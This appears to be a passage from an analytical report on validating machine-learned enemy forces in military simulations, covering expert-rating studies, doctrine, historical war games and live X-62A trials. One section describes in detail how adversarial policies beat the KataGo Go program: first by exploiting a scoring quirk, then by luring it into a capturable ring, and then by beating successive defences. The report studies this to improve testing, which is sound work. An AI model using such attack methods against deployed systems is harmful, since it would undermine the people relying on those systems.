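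Timing is also a problem, because the simulation manual normally requires accreditation before the official runs. Testers can roughly predict which conditions a scripted Red will create, but they learn which conditions a trained Red will create only by training it. According to the Department of Defense's AI manual, training again on the same inputs can also produce a different model. Evidence about one trained Red therefore does not automatically apply to the next. A workable order would be to train Red, freeze it, record the conditions it creates, validate the simulator for those conditions, and then make the official runs.

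A test agency could also accredit a learned Red for a narrower purpose. Accrediting it to find possible weaknesses for further investigation requires much less evidence than accrediting it to estimate how often Blue would lose, because later tests can rule out the false weaknesses.

None of this had clearly changed by late 2026. An information sheet from the Department of Defense (2026) still refers engineers to the 2024 instruction on validation. The Department of War's *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), issued under the department's new name, covers cyber testing. As of March, the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, according to the GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. The plan follows a recommendation to involve testers early in programmes and give them access to digital models of weapons, so the revision may not address simulated enemies.

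Stricter rules would also need people to apply them. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO warning that faster fielding could outpace the independent test office, DOT&E. Even without learned opponents, DOT&E still lists a need for an adequate, accredited set of missile-defence simulations with well-understood limits.

### Equipment and behaviour need different evidence

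The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) gives the Defense Intelligence Agency authority over models of foreign forces. That authority is broad enough to include how those forces behave, but the instruction doesn't explain how to validate behaviour. The evidence about behaviour differs considerably from the evidence about equipment.

| | Equipment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | How far away can the radar detect a fighter? | When would the crew switch the radar on? |
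| Evidence | Measurements, trials of captured or similar equipment, intelligence estimates | Exercises, doctrine manuals, captured or observed practice, expert opinion |
| Usual form of the answer | A number with a range of uncertainty | A habit, with exceptions |
| Effect of a new commander | Usually none | Possibly large |

Testers can divide a threat model into parts and find evidence for each. For a foreign missile, they might check the motor against observed flights, the aerodynamics against wind-tunnel tests of a replica, and the seeker against trials of a similar device. They also have to check the connections between the parts, because two accurate parts can still give wrong results together if, for example, one sends a signal later than the other is designed to receive it.

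If a missile's range is uncertain, testers can run the battle across the plausible values, but nobody can set similar bounds on the enemy's willingness to risk twelve aircraft to destroy one radar.

Records of behaviour are better evidence of what an enemy does than of what it would never do. A foreign analyst who watched only American training flights might conclude that US pilots would never make head-on gun attacks, even though only a peacetime safety rule forbids them. Doctrine has a similar weakness, since it describes how commanders should fight and may be out of date. If a learned Red uses a tactic, finding it in the enemy's manual is good evidence that the tactic is realistic, but not finding it there is only weak evidence that it is unrealistic.

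The rule against reusing data also applies to behaviour. A Red trained to imitate recorded exercises needs to be validated against other exercises, preferably with different commanders. Otherwise, a Red that has learned only one squadron's habits may appear to represent the whole air force.

### Why validation for a script does not carry over

Suppose testers have compared the simulator with live trials while a scripted Red was playing, and found it accurate. Let p(x) be the share of time that the script spends in condition x, such as a particular combination of range, altitude and speed, and let e(x) be the size of the simulator's error there. The average error during scripted play is

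E(p) = Σ p(x) e(x).

A learned Red divides its time differently, with shares q(x), so its average error is

E(q) = Σ q(x) e(x).

Suppose the simulator's hit probabilities are wrong by 40 percentage points for shots at very low altitude and by 1 point in all other conditions. A script that spends 2% of its time at very low altitude has an average error of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40 ≈ 1.8 points. If a learned Red learns to spend 60% of its time there because Blue's missiles rarely hit it, its average error in the same simulator is 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 40 = 24.4 points.

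Scripted trials do put a limit on the learned Red's error, but usually a useless one:

E(q) ≤ M × E(p),

where M is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). Here M is 30, so the limit is about 53 points. If the script never flies at very low altitude, the trials set no limit at all on the error there.

Testers might not notice the fault. If the script spent only 0.5% of its time at very low altitude, a random sample of 100 moments from its battles would have a 61% chance of including none at that height. The Department of Defense's simulation manual recommends designs that spread test points across the whole range of conditions, which is a better approach for a learned Red. But even a few variables produce far more combinations than most programmes could test live. The department's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that validation methods can't cover regions that lack live data and where a system's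 behaviour may be highly nonlinear.

After training, testers can compare the conditions in Red's winning battles with those for which the simulator is accredited. If most of the wins rely on conditions outside the accredited range, the win rate is a poor estimate of Blue's real losses. Discarding those wins would still be a mistake, because a real enemy can also fight in conditions for which US testers have no data. Testers can also use the comparison to identify the most useful live trials.

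### Rating behaviour: the Dutch F-16 study

Testers can measure how far a physics model's output departs from reality. Toubman explains that this is difficult for behaviour because a simulated pilot's decisions depend on too many interacting variables to test every case, and because no adequate measure of a "fault" exists. He therefore compared machine-made opponents with opponents that professionals had written for pilot training, and had expert pilots rate both.

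Toubman developed the rating form with four former instructor pilots. They first tried to define specific, observable incidents that would mark good or bad behaviour, but could not find satisfactory ones. They settled for nine statements about Red. Raters score eight of them from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the ninth from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

The machine-made opponents came from dynamic scripting, a learning method that selects rules from a library and gives more weight to those that help it win. Each group of four Red aircraft trained for 40 battles against each of two Blue starting formations. Sixteen active-duty Dutch F-16 pilots, with one former pilot filling in, then fought four machine-made and four professional opponents in a simulator without knowing which was which.

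Five weapons instructors rated recordings of these battles, also without knowing where the behaviour came from. The table paraphrases the nine statements and gives the mean scores Toubman reports.

| Statement | Professional | Machine-made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red forced Blue to change its plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Red forced Blue to change how it used its missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
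| Red came close enough to affect Blue's choices | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| Red threatened Blue while Blue was firing | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
| Red reacted to Blue's formation and position | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Red reacted to the reach of Blue's missiles | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
| Red flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Red behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
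| Red tested Blue's tactical skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

Toubman concludes that the machine-made opponents are valid for training "to a moderate extent", and interprets the two differences as signs that these opponents were more challenging. In a later interview with Militaire Spectator, a Dutch military journal, he said they were at least as good as the handwritten ones, which is a stronger claim than the thesis makes.

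The study was carefully blinded, but it tested machine learning in a favourable case. Toubman built the rule library from the professional opponents' own rules, plus small variations such as turning left instead of right, so the learned behaviour could not differ much from what professionals had written. A neural network like Red Force Response's is much less constrained, so the Dutch result is weak evidence of how experts would rate it.

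The professional opponents were also a modest standard, since the instructors rated them as behaving intelligently slightly less often than "sometimes". Matching them shows that a machine can replace a handwritten training opponent, but not that either one resembles a real enemy. None of the nine statements covers whether a particular air force would fight that way. That omission is reasonable in a study of training, which is meant to challenge the pilot, but a test of Blue against a named adversary would need to address it.

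Some instructors found the statement about physical realism unclear, and others said they had no means of judging it. Expert review of behaviour is therefore a poor way to catch errors in the simulated equipment. A pilot may approve of a sensible turn without noticing that the simulated aircraft is turning more tightly than the real one could.

### What "equivalent" means, and how far the raters agreed

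An ordinary statistical test that finds no difference doesn't show that two things are the same, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Toubman used an equivalence test instead. It starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by at least some margin δ, and looks for evidence that the difference is smaller. He set the margin with a published formula,

δ = 4.58 × s/√n,

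where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is roughly the number of ratings in each group.

The margins ranged from 0.59 to 1.00 points on a five-point scale, so some "equivalent" results allow for a difference of almost a full step, such as from "rarely" to "sometimes". The formula always sets the margin at about 3.2 standard errors of the difference, so the margin widens when raters disagree more, and the test finds equivalence whenever the observed difference is below about 1.6 standard errors. The six equivalent results show that this study could not clearly separate the two kinds of opponent. The people who will use the opponents should decide whether the remaining differences are small enough to ignore, and they should set the margin before seeing the ratings.

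Toubman measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, for which 1 means that the raters' scores are perfectly consistent and 0 means no consistency. The result was 0.651, with a 95% interval of 0.494 to 0.770, which he calls moderate. The accompanying statistics show that this figure describes the average of five raters. The reliability of a single rater is much lower:

r₁ = r₅/(5 − 4r₅) = 0.651/(5 − 4 × 0.651) ≈ 0.27.

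One instructor's opinion of a Red tactic is therefore weak evidence. By the same arithmetic, a panel would need about 24 instructors for its average to reach a reliability of 0.9. Few test teams could assemble that many, so clearer questions may be a more practical way to improve agreement.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. Five instructors from the same air force, for example, have had similar training and may share the same mistaken idea of the enemy.

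### Can experts tell a machine from a person?

Toubman lists the Turing test among the informal methods of validation. In a test of this kind, experts would watch a mixture of battles and label each Red as human or machine. Toubman's own raters did not have to guess whether a person or a machine had made the behaviour.

Suppose they label 100 recordings, half of each kind, and get 53 right. That is close to guessing, but the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 43% to 63%, so they may still have some ability to tell the two kinds apart. By guessing alone, they would get 60 or more right less than 3% of the time.

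Even a convincing result would have limited value for military testing. If Dutch pilots played the human Red, a machine that passes resembles a Dutch pilot, who may fight quite differently from the enemy. A machine may also fail only because the experts notice that it flies more smoothly than a person. Recordings of the real adversary would make a better comparison, but they are rare and seldom show a full battle.

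Human-like behaviour may also be the wrong standard. Gorton and colleagues note that uncrewed combat aircraft do not need to behave like human pilots. If the enemy's aircraft will be uncrewed, it is a weak objection to a learned tactic that no human pilot would use it.

### Do experts reward familiarity?

Expert review could defeat the purpose of a learned opponent, because experts may mark a tactic down for being unfamiliar, as some have done with surprising war-game results.

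The Dutch study contains signs of this. One instructor found several machine-made manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic, because they seemed to give no direct tactical advantage. Toubman suggests that future software might filter out such manoeuvres. Before the ratings began, he had changed the learning method because early versions looked erratic, switching between attack and defence. He thought this behaviour might be quite effective in automated battles but was too unlike a human's for training.

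The measure of validity has the same bias, because it is based on how closely the ratings of the machine-made opponents match the ratings of the professional ones. An opponent that scored far higher on every statement would count as less valid. Toubman departs from his own measure when he treats the two differences as encouraging.

A preference for familiar behaviour is easier to defend in training than in testing. The first criterion for an artificial opponent in BAE Systems' *Could we create an AI-driven tactics engine* is that trainees and instructors find its tactics credible. A student who faces bizarre opponents may learn the wrong lessons. In a test, however, a tactic that looks implausible could still defeat Blue.

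Test teams can reduce the bias by asking narrower questions. "Is this realistic?" leads experts to compare the behavior with what they have seen. Test teams can instead ask questions that draw on what the experts know, such as "Could the crew detect the launch from there?" or "How long would this order take to reach the second aircraft?" The Dutch instructors might have preferred such questions, since they said their training had taught them to work with quantifiable measures.

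An expert who rejects a tactic should also have to give a reason, because the team can often test that reason. If the expert says a manoeuvre gives no advantage, the team can replace it with level flight and rerun the battles. If Red then wins much less often, the manoeuvre does help, at least in the simulator. If not, the manoeuvre is probably a harmless leftover from training, and the team can remove it without losing the weakness that Red found.

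The team can also measure how often its experts reject real tactics. It could include, among the tactics they review, simulated versions of unusual ones that real forces have used, with names and places removed. Suppose the experts reject 80% of false tactics but also 30% of these real ones. If half of the learned tactics under review are real, a rejected tactic still has a 27% chance of being real. If the experts instead reject 60% of the real ones, the chance rises to 43%, and their rejection gives the team little reason to drop the tactic.

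The experts who rate a tactic should include both Blue's instructors and intelligence analysts who study the adversary. The instructors know how Blue fights and what worries its pilots. The analysts know more about the adversary's training, radio procedures and tolerance for losses, but may never have flown a fighter. The two groups should rate the tactic separately before discussing it, so that the more senior or confident people do not determine the ratings. If the instructors call a tactic absurd but the analysts have seen parts of it in a foreign exercise, the team should investigate it further, even if the average rating is low.

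## Judging whether a real adversary would find and choose the tactic

An enemy may be physically able to carry out a tactic and still never use it, either because nobody on that side thinks of it or because a commander rejects it. Testers often set aside a Red win for one of these reasons, but both need evidence. The best evidence on whether an adversary would think of a tactic comes from Go, where simulator flaws cannot explain a win.

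### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go players place stones on a grid, capture enemy groups by surrounding them, and score the territory they control. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained their attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. To predict KataGo's replies, the attacker could query KataGo's own network about any position, but it could not see the network's internal settings.

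The first attack won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The computer scoring rule then gave KataGo no credit for a large area containing a few doomed enemy stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so the wins depended on the scoring rule, much as some Red wins depend on a simulator. Once Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the attack lost all 1,000 test games.

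They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness in KataGo's play. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how often this attack beat the original, unpatched KataGo.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
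|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The attacker plays badly and loses to human amateurs. An expert panel would probably have rated its play incompetent, and a test team might have dropped it for that reason. But the weakness it found was real. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Others have since used the method against several other leading programs.

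### Access, luck and practice

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Finding it took a copy of the program, unlimited queries and about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Pelrine needed only the game records and his own skill to exploit it himself.

A military enemy could get similar access by capturing a drone, buying an export version or stealing the software. The copy might not have to be exact. Without retraining, the attack on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine, who could adapt the attack, beat Leela Zero even with Leela Zero examining 100,000 positions per move. A test that runs a frozen Red policy against a slightly different Blue from the one it trained on may therefore greatly understate what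 an enemy who can adapt could do.

An enemy without a copy might still find the weakness by luck. If one engagement in 500 happens to expose it, an enemy that fights 1,000 engagements has about an 86% chance of seeing it at least once, since

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

An enemy that came across the tactic by chance would still have to recognise what it had seen. Chance discovery matters far more for some systems than for others, because attack drones may fight thousands of times in a war, while a strategic bomber may fly only a few missions.

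A test team can roughly estimate how much access to Blue an enemy would need to find the tactic by training several Reds with different levels of access. Some would fight unlimited battles against Blue's real software, some would train against an imperfect copy, and some would have only recordings of Blue in action. If only the first group finds the tactic, protecting Blue's software becomes part of the defence, though an enemy without the software might still find the tactic using a different search method.

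Some discoveries are also much harder for people to copy than others. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Pelrine's attempts to copy three later attacks on KataGo. He managed one on his third attempt, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move. Another took him more than 20 attempts at 512 positions. The third, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, worked for him only when KataGo barely searched, although the computer attacker won 91% of its games at 512 positions. A team that gave its human operator only ten tries would have wrongly concluded that people could not carry out the second attack.

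### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began to win again. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The December 2023 figures below come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research.

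| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attack's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Newly trained attackers could beat all the defences in the table, mostly with new versions of the ring attack that would be no harder for a human to defend against than the old one. The table cannot be used to rank the defences because the attackers differ from row to row.

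Beating last year's Red is therefore weak evidence that Blue's engineers have repaired it. The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so a poorly funded enemy might give up. The practical test of a repair is to train a new Red against the repaired Blue and record how long it takes to win.

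### Doctrine as a rule, a probability or nothing

An enemy that finds a tactic may still decide not to use it. To judge whether it would, test teams usually consult the enemy's doctrine, the principles its forces write down and teach.

Some teams treat doctrine as a hard rule and remove every action it forbids. This makes sense for habits an enemy could not change quickly. For example, if enemy pilots have always waited for a ground controller's permission to fire, their radios, training and promotions may all depend on that system. But a hard rule also removes tactics, such as head-on gun attacks, that only custom or a peacetime safety rule prevents.

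Other teams ignore doctrine. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe software that tests military plans against an opponent that predicts where important units will go. They judge this opponent better than a rule-based one because it suppresses the planning side 31.8% more. Suppression is a sensible measure for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show how likely a real enemy is to fight that way.

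The argument for ignoring doctrine is strongest when an enemy is desperate. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, recall Admiral Chester Nimitz telling the US Naval War College that its games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. He was complimenting his hosts, so he probably overstated how much else they had anticipated. Deliberately crashing an aircraft into a ship was possible throughout the war, but Japan adopted it as an organised tactic only in late 1944, when its conventional air attacks were failing.

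Even when the stakes are high, crews under fire tend to do what they have practised, and a new tactic may need new equipment or months of training. Whether an adversary would adopt the tactic therefore depends partly on how many people would have to change their behaviour, and how quickly. A commander can decide overnight to hold aircraft back for a massed attack, but teaching fifty crews to time that attack to the second takes much longer.

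A middle course is to use doctrine to set the starting probability that an adversary would choose a tactic, then adjust it for evidence and incentives. However, doctrine may then be counted twice. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) compares several ways of generating Red's reply to a fixed Blue plan, one of which favours replies that fit doctrine. The paper describes its checks as deliberately limited, and one of them is a simplified battle in which a plan's combat power depends partly on how well it follows doctrine. An unorthodox plan therefore has less combat power simply because it is unorthodox, so the check cannot fairly test whether breaking with doctrine would give Red an advantage.

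### Rewarding wins and penalising unfamiliar play

Researchers who study the board game Diplomacy have a precise way to treat past behaviour as a probability. Seven players compete for control of Europe, and each needs temporary allies to do well. In the version researchers mostly study, players cannot send messages, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first trained a network to imitate human players. They then had a search program choose the policy π that maximised

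U(π) = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the expected reward and τ is the human-imitation policy. D measures how far π departs from τ:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)],

summed over all actions a. The weight λ sets the price of departing from human play. When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose Red can choose between a familiar tactic that wins 50% of battles and an unfamiliar one that wins 80%. In past exercises, the enemy used the familiar tactic 99% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the formula gives these results.

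| λ | Chance that Red uses the unfamiliar tactic | Red's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely large | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 74% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | 80% |

Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering λ. If victory becomes twenty times as valuable to the enemy, a commander with λ = 1 will act like one with λ = 0.05 and use the unfamiliar tactic 80% of the time instead of 1.3%. A commander who seems bound by doctrine in an exercise may therefore ignore it in a war for survival.

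If the enemy has never used a tactic and τ gives that tactic a probability of exactly zero, the penalty is infinite, and no reward can make Red choose it. The Diplomacy program had a similar limit in practice, because on each turn it considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from those to which the imitation network assigned the highest probabilities. A test team should give every physically possible tactic at least a small starting probability in τ.

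In Jacob and colleagues' experiments, imitation alone predicted human moves well but played weakly. Unpenalised search (λ = 0) was strong but didn't play like a human. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.001, it played better than the unpenalised search and predicted human moves more accurately.

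They also studied chess, where imitation networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Adding some look-ahead to a network trained on strong amateurs' games raised its accuracy at predicting their moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the gain was larger for stronger players. The gain is small, but it suggests that a Red trained only to copy recorded exercises would be weaker than the force it copies.

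Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2022) extended the method to train a program through self-play. They drew λ at random from several values, so the program learned to expect some players who follow custom closely and others who mostly pursue reward. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of the program ranked first and third among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. They averaged scores of 27% and 26%, compared with an equal share of about 14%. A program trained without human data had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it ranked 32nd in the tournament with 13%.

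Diplomacy rewards human-like play because other players have to understand and trust a potential ally. An enemy in battle has no such reason to be predictable, so these results do not show that a human-like Red would fight better. They support using the penalty more narrowly, to estimate how a competent enemy with known habits might behave. A test team could choose the λ that best predicts recorded exercises kept out of training, then lower it to represent higher stakes. Nobody can measure the right wartime value in peacetime, so the team should report Red's results for a range of values.

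Recordings of enemy forces are scarce, but the method may not need many. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers with a similar penalty and 30 minutes of human driving data. In tests among replayed human traffic, these drivers caused collisions in 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.1% for drivers trained without human data. However, the 30 minutes came from the same kind of everyday driving as the tests, and the same amount of data from a peacetime exercise would be a poorer guide to how an enemy would behave in a war.

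Cornelisse and colleagues also reverse the order of the two policies, using D(τ ‖ π) instead of D(π ‖ τ). This penalizes Red for giving up things that humans do, but limits the penalty for adding a tactic absent from the record. For example, if Red moved half of its choices to such a tactic, the penalty would be λ log 2, or about 0.69λ. This version is therefore better suited to a search for unexpected tactics.

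*Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) applies the idea to simulated drivers that try to make a self-driving car crash. Its reward for natural driving falls as the behaviour becomes less human, but never below zero. Past a certain point, stranger driving doesn't lower the reward any further, so a strong enough reward for causing a crash can still produce very strange driving.

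### Language models told to follow a doctrine

A test team could also ask a large language model to play an enemy commander and give it that enemy's doctrine. This is much cheaper than collecting recordings, but the model may not behave as instructed.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran the same war game with language models and with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The players advised the US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait and could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or calling up reserves. The researchers gave each model the players' backgrounds and asked it to simulate a team's discussion and decisions.

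The study found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious.

The most worrying result for a test team is that the models' choices did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues told them the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. A model that plays both of these in much the same way may also do so with a Russian and a Chinese commander. The models in this study are several generations old, and current ones may follow such instructions better, so a team would need to repeat the test with the model it plans to use. Everyone in the study also played Americans, so it provides little evidence of how well any model imitates a foreign force.

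*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes SANDKASTEN-I, a war-gaming model trained specifically on military material, and reports that its simulated enemy scored 85% for "historical realism against known adversary doctrine". But about 86% of the 2,847 war games in its training data came from US Army exercises, NATO exercises and American military colleges. The people playing the enemy in those games were presumably mostly Western officers, so the model may have learned how Western officers imagine the enemy. The training data also include output from US combat simulators, so the model could have learned those simulators' errors too.

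An easy way to check whether a model follows the doctrine it is given is to run the same battle many times with doctrine A and many times with doctrine B, then ask analysts who don't know which runs used which doctrine to sort the results. The team can also invent a doctrine with an unusual rule, such as never attacking before dusk, and count how often the model breaks it. A model that passes can follow written doctrine, but the real enemy may not follow it.

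### The carriers restored before Midway

Decisions about what an enemy would do can also hide a real weakness. A famous example comes from early May 1942, when the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed its attack on Midway Atoll in table-top games aboard the battleship *Yamato*.

The usual account comes from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In the game, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, an umpire, threw dice and scored nine hits, which sank the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, cut the hits to three, so that only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* reappeared in the next game, which covered later operations in the South Pacific. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships and the other two carriers in the striking force at Midway.

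Peter Perla, in *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), defends the ruling on the hits, although popular histories tell the episode as a simple story of arrogance. In the real battle, about fifty aircraft based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers without hitting any of them, and dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Perla thinks the more serious failure concerned what would happen if American carriers attacked from the flank while Japan's aircraft were away bombing Midway, a question also raised in the games.

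The fleet gave that question some thought. Its commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, wanted half of the carriers' attack aircraft kept ready to strike ships. But on the day of the battle, Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo began rearming those aircraft for a second attack on Midway before he knew that American carriers were nearby.

Historians also disagree about how far to trust Fuchida. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in *Shattered Sword* (2005), used Japanese records to reject his claim that the carriers were within minutes of launching a decisive strike when the dive-bombers arrived. This is a reason not to rely on the exact number of hits in his account of the war game, but it does not disprove that account, and Okumiya witnessed the game directly. Parshall and Tully also argue that the attacks from Midway mattered even though they missed, because they kept the Japanese flight decks too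 busy to prepare a strike.

Ugaki's ruling may therefore have been reasonable, even though the carriers were in real danger. A test team can miss a real danger in the same way if it corrects an inflated hit rate and stops there. It should also check whether anything else could have caused the same defeat. In this example, that would have meant replaying the attack with carrier aircraft instead of land-based bombers.

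Bringing the *Kaga* back was not necessarily wrong either. The next game needed a full fleet, and restoring a lost ship does no harm if the players record the loss and investigate it separately.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, a similar dispute followed Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise that combined live troops with computer simulation. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional Persian Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping. When Blue issued an ultimatum, he struck first, using cruise missiles and small boats. By the usual count, he sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

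The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They later restricted Red's choices, for example by controlling how it could use its air defences, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. He said the exercise had become a script for a Blue victory. The official report later acknowledged that limits on Red's free play had eventually made the outcome scripted. In their defence, the organisers said they could not stop after the opening battle because they had two weeks of experiments to run and thousands of live troops waiting.

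That defence justifies restoring the ships, but not the later restrictions if anyone then used Blue's victory as evidence that its methods worked. Micah Zenko, who wrote a history of the exercise in 2015, considers it corrupted.

Other commentators argue that Red's early success was itself artificial. They say that the small boats carried missiles too heavy for them, the couriers' messages arrived without delay, the exercise placed Blue's ships unrealistically close to shore, and the ships' defences did not work properly in the simulation. These claims are widely repeated, but the public evidence does not settle them.

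Some of the alleged flaws would matter more than others. Slow couriers would probably have done little harm to an attack planned in advance, since Red mainly needed to send the order to begin. If the boats could not carry their missiles, missiles launched from land and aircraft might still have sunk some of the ships. Whether the ships' position was realistic depends on the scenario. A fleet can often stay far out at sea, but ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz cannot avoid the coast, because the strait is only about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest. Faulty ship defences would be the most damaging flaw, because almost any large salvo would then have succeeded.

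The organisers could have tested these claims by replaying the opening attack with the alleged flaws corrected. Without such replays, neither the sinking of sixteen ships nor Blue's eventual victory reliably indicates what would have happened in a war.

There was better evidence that an enemy might choose one part of the tactic, attacking a warship with small boats. In October 2000, less than two years before the exercise, two suicide bombers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the destroyer USS *Cole* in Aden and killed 17 sailors. After that, nobody could reasonably dismiss Red's small boats on the grounds that no enemy would use them. However, the attack hit a single ship in harbour, so it does not show that a swarm could sink a fleet at sea.

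## Testing the tactic with real equipment and reporting what is unsettled

More simulation will not settle every argument about a Red tactic. Critics of Millennium Challenge say that Red's small boats carried missiles too heavy for them, and someone could have checked this by loading a dummy missile onto a boat. But most suspicious wins raise several doubts that need different tests. Full battles with real equipment cost too much to run for more than a few tactics, and even they leave some questions unanswered.

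### From the laboratory to the live trial

Testers usually bring in real equipment by stages. A surrogate in this table is a friendly vehicle that stands in for the enemy's.

| Stage | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real hardware fed simulated inputs | Whether the real computer reacts in time and reads its messages correctly | Whether the simulated inputs are right |
| Live vehicle against a simulated opponent | Whether a real aircraft and crew can fly the manoeuvre | Whether a real opponent would detect it or escape it |
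| Surrogate vehicle against Blue's real sensors | Whether Blue can detect and track the approach | Whether the enemy's vehicle performs like the surrogate |
| Live trial with both sides | Whether the tactic works when both sides sense and react | What real weapons would do, and how a real enemy would behave |

In the earlier example, Red fighters turn away as soon as Blue launches a missile. Engineers can feed recorded launch signals to a warning receiver in a laboratory and measure its delay. They would need flight tests to find out how often the receiver misses a launch against a bright sky. Even if the tactic fails both tests, it could still work for an enemy whose receiver is better than the friendly one the engineers tested.

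Safety limits can also change the tactic during a live trial. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a safety filter that they flew on the X-62A, the US Air Force's modified F-16. The filter blends the command from a pilot or an AI agent with a safe backup manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ)u₁ + λu₂,

where u₁ is the original command, u₂ is the backup command, and λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the aircraft nears a limit on height, position or G-force. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within its limits even when a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. If a learned Red flew with such a filter, testers would need a record of λ. With λ at 0.6 in the decisive second, the aircraft would mostly be flying the backup manoeuvre, so a failed attack would be poor evidence against the tactic.

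### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme is the best-known example of moving from simulated to live air combat. It ran the AlphaDogfight Trials and then put AI agents in the X-62A jet. Testers can use the AI-flown jet to represent a learned opponent.

In December 2022, AI agents from four developers flew the jet against simulated adversaries, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved at least a year.

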